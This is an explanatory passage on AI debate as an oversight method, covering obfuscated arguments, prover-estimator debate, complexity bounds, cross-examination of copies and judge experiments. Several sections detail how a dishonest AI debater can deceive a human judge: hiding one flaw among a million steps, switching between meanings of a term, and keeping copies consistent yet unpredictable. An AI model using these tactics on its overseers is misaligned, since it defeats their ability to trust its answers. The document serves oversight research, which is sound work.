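Alice can hide the error further by splitting each claim again. To defend any statement $X$, she picks a new even-odds statement $B$ and makes two claims:

$$B\Rightarrow X \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B\Rightarrow X)\Rightarrow X.$$

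The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense, so a claim is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. If $X$ is true, both claims are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims, each about equally likely to be the false one.

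An argument about primes that kept mentioning the digits of pi would fool nobody, but Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works in ordinary language. Alice picks a subclaim that is relevant to the question and should sound like something an honest debater would say. It would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then repeats this for each new claim. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything she wants.

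People also produce such arguments without meaning to. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a programmer who submits one giant function containing all the logic for a task. The reviewer can be fairly sure it has bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer may know where they are.

### Is RSA-2048 prime?

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge to codebreakers. When Barnes and Christiano wrote about it in 2020, nobody had found the two primes. But a computer can quickly tell that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't look for factors.

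In their example, the honest debater runs such a test, reports that RSA-2048 has prime factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it, and chooses $X$ so that both claims look equally likely to be wrong. (It's enough to search up to the square root of RSA-2048. Only one of the two primes is in that range, so exactly one of the claims is false.)

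The honest debater knows that one claim is false. But if he could reliably say which, he could do the same for each smaller range and find the factor after about 1,024 choices.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps is wrong but he doesn't know which. The judge now sees two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

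Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. The opponent should then have been able to find any mistake in the proof. The judge could also reject arguments that split a search into ranges. Barnes and Christiano use the example to show the structure of the problem, which they expected to be harder to recognize in practice.

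### Icebergs and train tracks

The practical cases came from physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano wrote out a tree of subquestions for the wrong answer to each. In one tree, the wrong answer is "It speeds up", which is supposed to follow from answering yes to two subquestions. More subquestions support each yes. At all the early forks, it is unclear which branch contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node.

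It is hard to recognize these trees by their length or by their need for every part to be right, because the honest trees looked much the same. Two partial honest trees had around 30 nodes each, with less than half the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between about 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. In another honest tree, about three icebergs, one node was so poorly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had ended there. The debater would have had to restructure that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

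Judges also can't identify an obfuscated argument by asking whether anyone would actually reach the conclusion that way. An honest expert may have relied on intuition and then have to build a separate argument for them.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the expert's reasons for thinking so might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach is messy and another clean, and a judge without that experience can't check the feeling. The same reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these trees, but nobody had tested this systematically. The trees therefore show that some capable people couldn't find the flaws, but not that every equally capable opponent would fail.

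### One flaw in a million steps

If Bob can't tell which half is wrong, he can only guess. In an argument of about a million steps, 20 halvings lead to a single step. If only one step is false and Bob picks halves at random, he reaches it in about one debate in a million. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, he would need about three million debates.

His chances are much better if a false conclusion requires many false steps:

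| Wrong steps needed, out of a million | Chance that one random check finds one | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 10,000 (1 percent) | 1 in 100 | about 300 |

The last row is the robust case that Chen and colleagues rely on. The number of checks in that case doesn't depend on the length of the argument, so an argument of a trillion steps would also need only 300.

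A judge can't make up for Bob's ignorance by asking how confident he is. Alice says that a given step is certainly right, while Bob's honest answer is that it is right with probability 0.999999. No person can tell these two probabilities apart by looking at the step. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the judge has enough resources to check millions of steps, both debaters can simply write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a person look for flaws.

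### From PSPACE down to MA

Barnes and Christiano had earlier hoped that debate could go beyond PSPACE. They had extended the theorem to NEXP by letting a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time, given a proof. This suggested that debate could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it that a person could follow step by step, even an exponentially long one. They never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but hoped that clever ways of representing a problem would let them find their way through such an argument.

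With obfuscated arguments, they concluded, polynomial-time debaters get the judge only as far as MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited power but may lie, sends a single proof $y$ of polynomial length. Arthur, who has polynomial time and can toss coins, checks it. A problem is in MA if some such Arthur, $V$, satisfies

$$\text{answer yes:}\quad \exists y\;\Pr[V(x,y)=1]\ge \tfrac23$$

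$$\text{answer no:}\quad \forall y\;\Pr[V(x,y)=1]\le \tfrac13.$$

This is NP with a judge who can toss coins, and under standard conjectures about circuits, the coins add nothing and MA equals NP.

Debaters limited to polynomial time can write out only polynomial-length arguments. If an argument is longer, Bob has to find the flaw without seeing all of it, and if the argument is also obfuscated, he can only guess where the flaw is. The judge can then trust only arguments that are short enough to write out and check in full, or robust enough for random checks to suffice, and a coin-tossing Arthur could check both kinds.

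This is a big loss compared with PSPACE, but debate is still useful. Arthur does a polynomial amount of work, which may be more than any person could do. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters do that work, and a person answers at most a few questions. Barnes and Christiano write that debate may still verify arguments too large for people to understand without help, but that those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

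They also believed that many important decisions lack arguments that are small or robust enough. Experts are often justified in being 90 percent sure of something, but they are much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that makes a layperson 90 percent sure and has only checkable steps. This is an expert judgement based on a few kinds of physics question, and nobody has counted how many important decisions lack such arguments.

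### When the AI has a shortcut

When an AI system reaches its answer by a shortcut, a version of the argument that a person could check may be far too long to write out. For example, if each of the system's 1,000 steps takes 1,000 smaller steps to check, the checkable version has a million steps.

Recursive debate is an attempt to avoid writing out every step. Alice writes out her own 1,000 steps, and Bob picks one he says is wrong. She breaks it into 1,000 smaller steps, Bob picks one of those, and a person judges it. Alice has written only 2,000 steps. With another level of detail, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

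This fails if Bob doesn't know which step to pick. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the debaters' shortcuts as a second oracle, alongside human judgement, that can answer yes, no or "I don't know". Alice can write an argument in which the honest answer to all 1,000 steps is "I don't know", claim to know every answer, and get just one wrong. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million. A shortcut that solves the original question may not help with the steps Alice chooses, just as a primality test doesn't show which range contains a factor.

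One proposed remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes he has secretly chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly says no, he can prove it. If she admits that she doesn't know, her claims about RSA-2048 look doubtful.

This requires Bob to make a question that looks like the ones in the debate and whose answer he already knows, which he can't do for some problems. For example, Bitcoin miners look for an input that makes a cryptographic function's output meet a fixed target, such as starting with a long run of zeros. Bob can't produce a solved puzzle of this kind without solving it himself. If the target could be any string, he could choose the input first and use its output as the target.

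A reader objected that even where Bob can plant an answer, Alice could say "I don't know" to the planted question and still claim to know the original one. Bob would then have to show that the two questions are equally hard. The person who replied agreed and admitted that nobody knew how to make the protocol work.

### Estimating the flaw instead of finding it

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first published in June 2025, relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator:

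1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply about the original claim. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
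5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she disputes. It becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small opening reward if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

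The protocol works only if Alice has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in its subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$\Pr[\text{subclaim } i \text{ wrong}]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

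This has to hold however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion depends on all 100 steps being right, $\rho$ is 100, because the errors might never coincide and would then add up. If two-thirds of many studies support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that $\rho$ is only 4, because a quarter of the studies in favour (a sixth of all the studies) would have to change sides to change the conclusion.

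Suppose a drug has had just three trials, two of which found that it works, and the conclusion again follows the majority. Here $\rho=2$, because an error in either favourable trial would change the result. With one round of subclaims, the protocol gives the opening reward a weight of $1/\rho^2=1/4$, the consistency check a weight of $1/\rho=1/2$, and the person's verdict a weight of 1.

If both debaters are honest, Alice gets 0.25. Now suppose Bob says there's only a 20 percent chance that the drug works. Her average opening reward falls to 0.05. If Bob then tells the truth about the trials, his estimates are inconsistent, and she gains half of 0.8, or 0.4. To stay consistent, he has to give each favourable trial a 40 percent chance of being wrong. She picks one, a person confirms it, and she again gains 0.4. Either way, Alice ends up with more than 0.25, so Bob does worse than if he had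 been honest.

The table also shows the case where the argument is a chain of 100 steps that must all be right and the protocol still uses the weights for $\rho=2$.

| Argument | What happens | Opening | Consistency | Person's verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trials, true conclusion | Both are honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three trials, true conclusion | Bob says 20 percent, then is honest about the trials | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
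| Three trials, true conclusion | Bob says 20 percent and spreads the doubt to match | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100-step chain, true conclusion | Bob says 20 percent and spreads the doubt to match | 0.05 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 100-step chain, false conclusion | Alice lies, and Bob thinks each step has a 1 percent chance of being the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Bob can't find the flaw but doesn't need to. He says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99 percent likely to be right. These estimates are consistent with each other and, as far as either debater can tell, accurate. If Alice bets that a step is more likely to be right than Bob says, she wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

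The fourth row shows that this defence also hurts an honest Alice with a long chain, because Bob can spread his false doubts so thinly that no single step exposes them. Setting $\rho=100$ would make honesty Bob's best strategy again, but Alice's guaranteed reward would fall to 1/10,000.

### What each side can count on

The theorem covers arguments of any depth $d$. An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, even if Bob has unlimited computing power, on questions where her argument is $\rho$-stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Bob has a different guarantee. For every way Alice might play, there is an estimator using moderately more computation than she does who keeps her average down to at most

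$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If a question has no stable argument, the protocol may fail to reward the truth, but it still doesn't reward lies. Developers could see from Alice's low average score that training hadn't worked.

Both guarantees have limits that matter for training. Bob's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so an individual lie may succeed. It also ensures only that a good Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this with a procedure that repeatedly corrects Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The best Bob depends on how Alice plays, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times during training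 for each update to Alice.

"Moderately more computation" can still mean a lot of computation. With $q$ subclaims at each level, Bob must assign a probability to each of $2^q$ combinations, and the theorem's bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$. The bound also grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$ to separate lies from honest answers. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as $\rho^{2d}$, while checking every statement at the bottom of the tree takes $q^d$. For deep trees, the theorem guarantees that the protocol saves work only if $q$ is greater than $\rho^2$. With $\rho=4$, that means at least 17 subclaims per level, which makes $2^{3q}$ about two million billion. A trained Bob might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

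A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The definition now uses the separate probability of each subclaim, while the 2025 version used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

### The price of a sensitive conclusion

In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026, Bob picks a subclaim at random. The protocol uses the same notion of stability but makes Bob's task easier. Before picking, he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subclaims, and if he does, she loses immediately. For example, if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority.

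To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$. For every set of subclaims that could overturn the conclusion by being wrong together, the weights must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is the argument's fractional block sensitivity:

$$\rho=\min \sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge1\ \text{ for every overturning set } B.$$

This is the same $\rho$ as in the stability condition. Bob can also use it to choose among the subclaims, by picking each with probability $t_i/\rho$.

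Suppose a conclusion holds only if one key trial is sound and at least one of two supporting trials is too. It could then be overturned by errors in the key trial alone or in both supporting trials. Bob can give the key trial a weight of 1 and the others 1/2 each, so $\rho=2$. He then checks the key trial half the time and each supporting trial a quarter of the time. Whichever way Alice lies, he has at least a 50% chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked among the three evenly, he would catch a lie about the key trial only a third of the time.

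Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the number of debates needed grows with $\rho^d$. Their proof that no protocol can do much better gives a minimum. If a method's error rate is at most $e$, Bob and the judge together have to consult human judgement at least

$$(1-2e)\,\rho^d$$

times. With $\rho=4$, five levels and an error rate of 5 percent, that is 922 consultations. This includes the verdicts that Bob predicts as well as the ones that real people give. For a chain of a million steps, halved 20 times, $\rho$ is 2 at each level and $\rho^d$ is about a million, so Bob and the judge can't do much better than checking every step.

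The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger because they hold for each question separately and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol also avoids the factor of $2^{3q}$ in the earlier bound on Bob's work, although he still has to solve for the weights.

Bob never has to decide whether a subclaim is true, so a fairly simple program could play his part if it had the rule for combining the subclaims. This makes the debate more like an audit than a contest between experts. It also closely matches Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that the judge can trust an argument only if random choices would be likely to find a flaw. There is now a proof that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. A method that used more of what Bob knows about people's judgements, or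 about where a particular kind of argument tends to go wrong, could do better.

### Does this solve the practical problem?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment.

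Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why the result shouldn't significantly change people's views. Many people had thought that a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, and the new protocol prevents that. Barnes replied that she had always thought the problem was the honest debater's. A judge could already refuse to believe any argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject honest arguments with the same structure. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

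The fourth row of the table supports her. Stability keeps liars from profiting from obfuscation, but it doesn't help an honest Alice whose only argument is a long chain of true steps, so she still can't count on winning.

Barnes understood the original definition to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 version allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, so it admits chains, but with a $\rho$ so large that the debaters save no work compared with checking every step. Barnes said that what matters is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying, which depends on the argument's stability and length. Irving added that Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims. Otherwise she could rewrite almost any question as a polynomial, much as in the proof that IP = PSPACE. There would then be plenty of independent evidence for the answer, but she might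 be unable to work out any of it.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes that the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the material she is working from. If Alice is much stronger or very different, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't answer.

Barnes saw two ways the practical problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments could be rare, because they are hard to construct for most claims or because there is usually a short, stable argument for the truth. She thought it plausible that her own recipe for constructing them often fails, and that the honest debaters in her physics trials could have won by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might find a protocol for telling whether the debaters would recognize a flaw if there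 was one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma about a primality test is right, but not whether a range contains a factor. A judge who could verify this difference could trust some long arguments.

Pfau suggested finding out how often stable arguments exist by holding debates about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would be able to see the proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence that it is more natural would look like.

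Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when the statements at the bottom of the tree, which people judge directly, have enough independent support. Agreement between independent methods near the top isn't enough. Suppose Alice supports a claim about an iceberg with a calculation, a simulation and an experiment, each of which takes 1,000 steps that must all be right. To defend a false answer by majority, she has to put one false step in each of two methods. Bob picks one of those two methods two times out of three and then finds its false step one time in 1,000, so he catches her once in 1,500 debates. If she had used only the calculation, he would have caught her once in 1,000, though she would have had only one false argument to construct.

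Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might handle precise and fuzzy claims differently. They would write mathematical subclaims as Lean proofs, which a machine can check however long they are, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The Lean part looks practical now that a computer can check 17 million lines of proof in minutes. But the physics trees don't clearly fit either category, because they are long chains in which every step matters, and many of the steps are in ordinary language that a proof checker can't read.

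## What if the ideas do not fit in the debate?

Bob can know exactly where Alice's argument goes wrong and still lose if the debate is too short to describe what they are arguing about. In the halving debate, Alice writes down the state of the computation halfway through. This is easy for a 30 by 30 Game of Life board, which takes 900 bits, but a board a million cells wide and a million high takes a trillion bits, and she has to write down a new state every round.

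The PSPACE theorem excludes cases where the ideas don't fit in the debate. Irving and colleagues say that debate can simulate a process for an exponential number of steps only "as long as the state is polynomial size". Cleverer rules wouldn't help if everything the debaters write is public and the transcript has polynomial length. A computer can search all the possible transcripts with polynomial memory, so debate can't decide questions that need more than polynomial memory. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that such questions exist.

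The obstacle is how much the debaters have to write, not how much the judge has to read, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed can be very little.

### The iceberg's displacement

A team at OpenAI ran into this limit in 2019 with much smaller ideas. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates about short physics problems in which each debater had 250 characters for a claim and the two to four claims supporting it. Few unfamiliar concepts can be defined precisely in that space, and the dishonest debaters took advantage of this.

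One problem concerns an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This is wrong, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and losing the air hardly changes the weight. But her argument is hard to attack, because "the iceberg" has two meanings:

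| "The iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water have to spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| the ice alone | yes, because more of the ice is under water | no, because the ice only makes up for the lost air |
| the ice and the air | no | yes |

Alice needs a yes in both columns, but neither meaning gives her both. So she says she meant the ice alone when Bob disputes that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air when he disputes that the water spills over. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

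If there were only two meanings, Bob could ask which one Alice meant. But "displacement" might also mean the water that the ice's weight pushes aside, or include displaced air. "Weight" is ambiguous too, since the air holds the iceberg up very slightly. If the debaters can't settle all these ambiguities in the space they have, she will always have at least two meanings left.

Bob could also explain to the judge that Alice has switched meanings, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The explanation they suggest is about 220 characters long, which is nearly all the space Bob has for his objections. The judge can't simply penalize ambiguity either, because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too.

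Even a debate about counting primes can go wrong if the wording is ambiguous. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. These add up to five, and both counts are correct if "between 5 and 10" includes 5. By counting 5 twice, Alice avoids the false count she would have had to give in the earlier prime-counting debate.

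### A state too large to describe

One question can settle what "between" means, but not what a trillion-bit state looks like. Suppose Alice describes such a state in 1,000 characters of eight bits each. There are at most $2^{8{,}000}$ descriptions of that length and $2^{10^{12}}$ possible states, so the average description fits at least $2^{999{,}999{,}992{,}000}$ states.

Bob can still get through the first round. The starting state and the false final state that Alice claims may both be simple. If the process can run backwards as well as forwards, exactly one middle state follows from the starting state, and exactly one leads to Alice's final state. These two middle states differ in at least one bit, so Bob asks her for that bit and attacks whichever half of the process her answer makes false.

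A few rounds later, the debate is about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. Many versions of the middle may fit some version of the beginning, and many others may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. Alice can keep choosing among these versions of the middle as Bob asks questions. Barnes and colleagues conclude that a polynomial number of questions isn't enough for Bob to find out which half contains the error.

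### Asking a copy what it meant

Their remedy is to let debaters question copies of each other. They call this cross-examination, a name that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for the single-step challenge. It works like this:

1. Bob picks something Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it.
2. The question goes to a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing it. The copy has seen nothing that happened later.
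3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning. If it says the ice alone, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

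The copy might also refuse to answer or say that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope Bob could then rephrase the question and quote the evasions. If Alice later relied on a claim that her copy had declined to endorse, he could quote that refusal too. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

For the trillion-bit state, questioning copies of Alice has the same effect as making her write down every state in advance. Bob can ask a copy of Alice as she was at the start of the debate for any bit of any state, and the copy has to answer without knowing where the dispute will lead. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a table that nobody has to write out. Bob uses the table to find a false half each round, until one step of the computation is left. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read.

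### From PSPACE to NEXP

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning copies of them extends the range of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

For example, suppose a short program generates a logical formula with $2^{100}$ variables. The formula is a list of clauses, each involving three variables, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. A proof would be a list of $2^{100}$ values, far too long for a transcript.

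In the simplest public debate, Alice says yes and Bob names a clause for her to satisfy. She looks at the clause and picks three values that make it true. She can do this for any ordinary clause, even if no single set of values satisfies all the clauses, so she always wins.

Now suppose Bob can question copies of Alice. If the formula can't be satisfied, any table of values that Alice has in mind breaks at least one clause, and Bob names that clause. If she gives the values from her table, the judge sees that the clause is false. If she changes a value, Bob asks fresh copies about that variable alone, so they don't know which clause is in dispute. If each copy has at least an even chance of giving the value in the table, the chance that none of ten copies contradicts her is less than 1 in 1,000.

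NEXP is known to be larger than both P and NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger than PSPACE. So in the idealized model, the questioning of copies provably lets a judge decide more than they could alone or with a written proof, but nobody has proved the same for ordinary debate.

Evan Hubinger described another way around the memory limit in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He let AI systems refer to a text of any size by a pointer, a short label for the text. He proved that amplification with pointers can in theory solve any problem that a computer can solve at all. In the comments, one reader objected that no physical machine could play these games optimally, so safety arguments that assume optimal play might not apply to anything people could build. Another replied that it was still useful to know what would happen under optimal play.

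The same objection applies to the NEXP result. Bob has to know all of Alice's table and where it goes wrong. A real Bob may not know this, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. He may not even know what her copies will say, since two identical models can work on different parts of a question. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. They thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

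### Copies that must agree but not be predictable

Questioning copies also gives a dishonest Alice an incentive to make her copies' answers consistent with each other but unpredictable to Bob. If Bob is a copy of the same model, he can predict whatever her copies can predict about each other.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they play different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock will lose to a team that plays paper. If its members choose at random instead, they will match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the debate game also has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change). In that case, training might never settle, which is a serious problem because the argument for debate is about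 how debaters behave once it has.

The method is even more awkward with human debaters, who can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues propose two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to an earlier round. The opponent commits to that answer, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep rewinding forever.

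The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the earlier point and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and a reader found a flaw in it. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should challenge, even against an honest opponent.

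Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments, but it drops both the questioning of copies and counterarguments in general. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists restoring both as an open problem. It also says that all existing protocols, including this one, are insufficient in some way.

### Judging words you do not understand

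Questioning can establish which of several meanings a debater intended, but it doesn't help much if the judge understands none of them. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They argue until the dispute comes down to four statements from category theory:

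1. A forgetful functor has the free functor from Set to Group as its left adjoint.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. Every left adjoint is unique.
4. There is a unique free functor from Set to Group.

Alice accepts the first three and rejects the last. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the last statement seems to follow from the others, and can rule for Bob. Alice can't avoid this by rejecting the earlier statements one at a time, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

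The argument in this example depends on what "unique" means. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning there can be several, but they are all equivalent in a precise sense. If "unique" means this throughout, the conclusion is fine. If Alice takes the last statement to mean that there is only one such functor, she is right to reject it. A judge who checks only the pattern of the words would miss the difference, just as they might miss the two meanings of "the iceberg". Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about the procedure, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looked logical but had a hidden flaw.

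They also consider a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE if the statements have polynomial size, because each statement can include whatever the next one needs. Similarly, a Go board shows the current position, so an amateur can check each move without remembering the whole game.

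But people don't usually restate everything relevant in each sentence when they argue. A debater might define a term in statement 4 and use it slightly differently in statement 90, and no three consecutive statements would contain both. Irving and colleagues suspected that people judging this way would be weaker or make more mistakes. They also had broader doubts about unfamiliar concepts. A judge can check a mechanical procedure without understanding its terms, but people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody has formalized.

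### Missing facts and missing concepts

Recent experiments have mostly tested judges who lack facts rather than concepts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For one question, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. This is encouraging, but a person can understand both answers to the aircraft question without learning any new concepts.

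Carro and colleagues also had to restrict ambiguity. They worried that a model trained to be truthful would interpret its assigned false statement so loosely that both debaters would say the same thing in different words. They therefore required each debater to stick to a broader position, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They could write these positions in advance because they already knew the answers, but people supervising a system that knows more than they do would not.

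Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with debate experiments in general. Researchers can hide information from the judge, but future AI systems may also reason better than the judge and be more persuasive, and hiding information doesn't reproduce those advantages. Researchers can instead use a weaker AI model as the judge, but it may be too weak to follow the arguments.

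One possible response is to teach people new words for the concepts they lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that a new word can stand for an idea that would otherwise take a paragraph or a book to explain each time. That would save a lot of space in a debate, but the paper adds that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the reverse, teaching new words to language models. They trained each word on examples of a concept, such as flattery or incorrect answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model could often define the word. To check a definition, they put it in a model's instructions and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word. Some definitions passed even though they contained "machine-only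 synonyms", words that affected the model in the same way but that people would not see as related.

They didn't test this in debates, but it suggests that questioning Alice's copies wouldn't expose one kind of ambiguity. The copies could all define a term in the same words and use it consistently while the judge misunderstood the definition. Bob would have to notice the misunderstanding and explain it in words the judge already knew.

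## What about questions of evidence, expertise and value?

The debates described so far end at one decisive step, such as a number that isn't prime or a cell with the wrong value. But when a historian explains why a government fell, or a doctor recommends surgery, there is often no such step. The answer may depend on many weak pieces of evidence, on expert judgment, or on what the patient cares about.

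### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a museum wants to know whether a certain artist painted a picture. The pigments are right for the period, the signature looks wrong, and nobody can trace the picture before 1900. None of this is conclusive, and a debate that covered only the signature could easily reach the wrong answer.

Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could state a summary of all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. For example, an honest summary might score each consideration, with positive numbers in favour of the artist:

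| Pigments | Canvas | Brushwork | Signature | Missing history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

To argue that the picture is a fake, Alice needs a negative total, so she has to misstate a score or leave out an item. Bob then points to the false score or names the missing item, and the judge examines only that, as in the prime-counting debate.

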